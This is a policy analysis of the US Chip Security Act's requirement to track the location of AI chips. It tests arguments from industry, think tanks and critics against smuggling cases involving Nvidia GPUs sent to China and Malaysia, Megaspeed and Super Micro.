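In July 2025, industry trade associations told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome" and might not achieve their purpose, according to Transformer. Critics added that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while the original bill allowed 180 days. Supporters replied that the chips already contained the necessary keys, so new software would be enough. The supporters have mostly turned out to be right. The bill now allows a year, and Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. But the objection partly holds in the Tampa case, because the A100s that allegedly reached China may be unable to sign a reply securely.

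Security critics compare tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to build a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

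The cases cannot show whether chip tracking would be secure. The accused allegedly tampered with boxes, labels, leases and invoices, but nobody has accused them of attacking a chip's software, which they had no need to do. A flaw in the tracking software would also mostly affect honest customers, who don't appear in indictments.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology. Nvidia has the same worry, and China's Huawei would gladly sell to customers who leave. Supporters answer that tracking could make Washington more willing to approve sales to countries where it fears smuggling. The cases give supporters some evidence that foreign governments would accept tracking. Singapore asked other governments to help trace its servers, and Malaysia introduced export permits, so both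 evidently want to know more about the chips that pass through their ports. Private buyers may feel differently, and Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies outside the United States will be the first real test of whether they go elsewhere.

The cases much more strongly support Tech Policy Press's objection that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Megaspeed is the best example. Citing The New York Times, McGuire writes that the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company became its owner and about three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. A ping would have correctly placed a chip in its Malaysian data centre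 but revealed none of this. Supporters can fairly say that tracking was never meant to identify customers. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour location checks, propose separate checks on buyers' ownership and on whom cloud companies serve.

Sellers usually know the first buyer of advanced chips, and in the Super Micro case they even knew the warehouse. They lacked reliable evidence of what happened next. Some supporters of tracking overstate the problem it would solve. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, says "we have no idea where they go" about advanced chips.

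CSIS also asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Judging by these cases, they cannot, because Hsu's company and Megaspeed both kept receiving chips after officials had become suspicious. AI Frontiers argues that better leads would help an understaffed agency use its people well, which is true if it has staff available. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap. They would have exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the checking. McGuire, by contrast, says Megaspeed shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. The Taiwanese indictment supports his view, since the people who vouched for the buyer's data centre allegedly worked for Nvidia and Super Micro.
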